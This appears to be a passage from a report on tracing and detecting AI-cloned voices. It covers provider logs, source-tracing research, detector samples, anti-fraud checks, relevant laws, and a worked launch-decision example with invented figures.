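Logs are the most direct way for a provider to trace a reported clip. For every clip it generates, the provider stores the account, the time, the voice and the text, perhaps with a compact fingerprint of the sound. When someone reports a clip, staff transcribe it, search the logs for the words and compare the audio. This can work even when a phone line has destroyed the watermark, but only if the provider kept the record. OpenAI doesn't allow voice creation under its "zero data retention" setting, but eligible customers can use that setting when they generate speech with GPT-Live. OpenAI would then know who created a voice but might have no record of the speech generated with it.

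A provider can also train a classifier to detect its own output, as Meta did for Voicebox. This is easier than general detection, because the provider can make as many training clips as it likes and update the classifier with each new version of its generator. Meta called its classifier highly effective, but its announcement gave no error rate. Testing such a classifier requires both genuine speech and speech from other companies' generators, because a classifier that flags all synthetic speech will wrongly attribute competitors' clips to the provider.

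#### Source tracing

Outside investigators don't have the logs, but they can try to identify which generator made a clip already known to be synthetic. This is called source tracing. The field is young, and Wang and colleagues note that it had a special session at the 2025 Interspeech conference.

Tracing works very well on known generators. In *Anchoring the Unknown*, Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues (2026) trained a tracer on 110 generators, counting versions of the same model as one. It identified the right generator for 99.76% of new clips. They then added test clips from ten generators missing from the training data. At a threshold meant to catch 95% of clips from unknown generators, the tracer wrongly marked about 2% of clips from known ones as unknown. When they counted each version separately, that error rate rose to 9.6%.

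Knowing only that the generator is unknown is of little use to an investigator. In *Towards Zero-Shot Attribution of Synthetic Speech via Audio-Text Contrastive Retrieval* (2026), the same team tried to identify generators that their tracer had never trained on. The tracer compares a clip with written descriptions of many generators and ranks the descriptions by fit, so adding a new generator requires only a description.

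The tracer's average score of 58.4% is a mean reciprocal rank, in which a clip scores 1 if the right generator comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The tracer ranked the right generator first for somewhere between 17% and 58% of clips. The low end assumes the right generator always came first or second, because 0.17 × 1 + 0.83 × 0.5 is about 0.584. Even when the tracer missed, it often picked a generator with the same vocoder or a similar design, which could help an investigator narrow the search.

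Results on unfamiliar recordings are much worse. *The Hidden Cost of Pairwise Verification in Synthetic Speech Source Tracing* (Firc, Lička and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software can tell if two clips came from the same generator. The unfamiliar recordings came from *STOPA* (2025), a dataset built for source tracing. The equal error rate (EER) was 28% to 32%, depending on the method. At a threshold that wrongly matched 0.1% of unrelated pairs, every method found only about 1% of the true matches.

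Suppose a platform has 10,000 synthetic clips, 100 of them from one company's model. If attribution software detects 1% of that company's clips and wrongly attributes 0.1% of the others to it, the software would correctly identify one clip and misattribute about ten. A match from this software is therefore not enough evidence to close an account.

The high scores on familiar data may also come partly from recognising the speaker instead of the generator. In ordinary datasets, many generators produce the voices they were trained on, so the voice can give away the generator. Firc and colleagues cite earlier work in which a tracer's score fell from about 0.99 to 0.74 (1 is perfect) once every clip had the same speaker. The voice would not help in the same way if someone cloned an executive. Closely related models are also hard to tell apart. When two had the same design and training data, classifiers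 trained specifically to separate them had EERs of 39% to 50%, which is close to guessing.

So source tracing can suggest where to look. A matching log entry is much better evidence, and only the provider can supply it.

### Giving samples to detector builders

For the fifth ASVspoof contest, Wang and colleagues collected spoofed speech from an international team of contributors, who ran both recent and older generators. A company can likewise give detector builders speech from its model before launch. It might send 2,500 clips, the number per generator in one experiment by Huang and colleagues. The clips should cover many consenting speakers and several languages, with and without the watermark, and some should pass through a real phone line. The company should keep a second set, with different speakers, to check whether the updated detectors improved.

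Sending detector builders samples of a new model's speech before its release would let them train their detectors on it before fraudsters could use the model. The benefit is likely to be large, since the detector that Hong and colleagues built did far better on generators it had trained on than on newer ones.

Samples don't help a bank that installs detector updates once a year, and they don't correct a badly set threshold. They also help only if detector builders use them. Anyone could have generated training clips with YourTTS, the hardest attack in the contest's open condition, but the contestants didn't know it would be in the test.

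### When nobody detects the clone

Some voice clones will get past every detector, so banks and families need checks that don't depend on how a voice sounds. There is plenty of advice about such checks, but little evidence that following it works.

| Protection | Best available evidence |
|---|---|
| Calling back on a known number | Calls to the real person exposed the frauds in Martinez and Kolkata, after the victims had paid |
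| A second approver | The operations department at a New York investment firm stopped a $2.85 million transfer |
| A delay on large transfers | Banks and police often recover money when victims report quickly |
| A family code word | Expert advice only |

*When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) describes the Kolkata case, in which a 67-year-old man sent 95,990 rupees, about $1,000, to someone who sounded like an acquaintance with a relative in hospital. He then contacted the acquaintance, who had never called. As in Martinez, one conversation with the real person uncovered the fraud. This is good evidence that calling back works, but not that frightened people will remember to do it. The number also has to come from the victim's own records, because a fraudster will readily supply a false one.

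A second approver helps only if they check something for themselves. If two employees each approve half of the fake requests they see, and decide independently, a quarter of fake requests get through, compared with half if the second employee signs because the first one did. At Fideuram, where the order came from the real chairman, a second signature would have added little unless the person signing had called the chief executive.

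The evidence for delaying large payments is indirect, because it measures recovery after a transfer. Seth reports that India's system for reporting financial cyber-fraud had saved more than 111 billion rupees by June 2026, across 3.28 million complaints, or about 34,000 rupees per complaint. These figures and the FBI's on frozen transfers both show that money is easier to stop in the first hours, so holding a large payment for a day should help. But a fraudster who knows about the delay can use it to keep pressuring the victim.

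Seth and a marketing professor quoted by Arshad both recommend a family code word, but neither cites a test of one. A code word is free and probably worth having, but people may forget it or blurt it out in a panic. Researchers could study forgetting without frightening anyone. They could ask a few hundred families to agree on a word, then check three months later, without warning, who still knows it.

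### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark it in a form that software can read. The marks must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible, so a provider will want test results that show how well its marks work. People who use such a system to make a deepfake generally have to disclose that it is artificial. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. The European Commission later proposed giving providers more time to add marks if their systems were already on the market, so the provider of an older product should check the amended Act for its deadline. The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover Article 50.

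India's 2026 amendments to its IT Rules took effect on February 20. Seth describes them as strengthening the requirements for labelling synthetic content and tracing where it came from.

Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* reports that the US Federal Communications Commission made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal in February 2024, the month after the New Hampshire call. The ban generally applies only to calls made without the recipient's prior consent, because the commission ruled that such voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on telephone calls.

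California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of generators with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in audio, images and video and to offer a free tool that can detect it. A 2025 amendment moved the start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026, which was also the original EU date. OpenAI had added its audio watermark by July 31, perhaps because of the deadline.

Fraudsters will ignore all of these laws. The laws mainly affect legitimate providers, who now have to mark speech that many of them used to release unmarked.

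### A worked decision

Suppose a company wants to offer voice cloning to anyone with a bank card. Before testing, it writes down a limit for each test and what it will do if the product does not meet that limit. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Test | Limit | Result | If the product misses the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else reads the consent sentence | No clones in attempts on 300 people's voices | 0 of 300 | No public cloning |
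| A synthetic voice reads the consent sentence | No clones in attempts on 300 people's voices | 12 of 300 | No public cloning |
| The service refuses honest customers | Under 4% | 8 of 500 | Fix before launch |
| The checker finds a watermark in genuine phone recordings | None in 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | No public checking tool |
| Staff find the account behind a clip played over the phone | At least 95% | 198 of 200 | No cloning for anyone |
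| An outside detector catches clones on phone calls, with 1% false alarms | At least 80% | 174 of 300 at first, 264 of 300 after the company shared samples | Share samples and delay the launch |

The company delayed the launch by six weeks so that the detector's builder could train on its samples, and then repeated the last test with new speakers. The one remaining failure was that synthetic speech got past the consent check in 4% of attempts, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. At 4%, 5,000 attempts a month would produce about 200 unauthorised clones.

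The product passed five of its six tests, as the sales team points out, but it failed the one on consent. The company had decided beforehand that this failure would rule out public cloning, even if the watermark results were good. It therefore launches with preset voices for everyone and offers cloning only to businesses whose identity staff have checked. Each business can clone at most 20 voices, and staff call every speaker on a number they found themselves before activating the voice. The company doesn't publish the weights, because four of the six tests measured safeguards that wouldn't apply to a downloaded model.

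It also agrees on what will trigger new tests:

- Before releasing a new model version, language or way of accessing the product, the company repeats all six tests on it.
- When an important new generator comes out, the company tries synthetic consent readings from it within two weeks.
- If the company confirms that someone cloned a voice without consent, it stops creating new voices the same day and resumes once it has found and fixed the cause.
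- Every three months it checks the outside detector again, and sends new samples if the detector catches fewer than 80% of clones.

Before the company opens cloning to the public, it must fix the consent check, and attempts to clone 300 new people's voices must all fail. Some of the synthetic readings in these attempts must come from a generator that the team that fixed the check didn't use.
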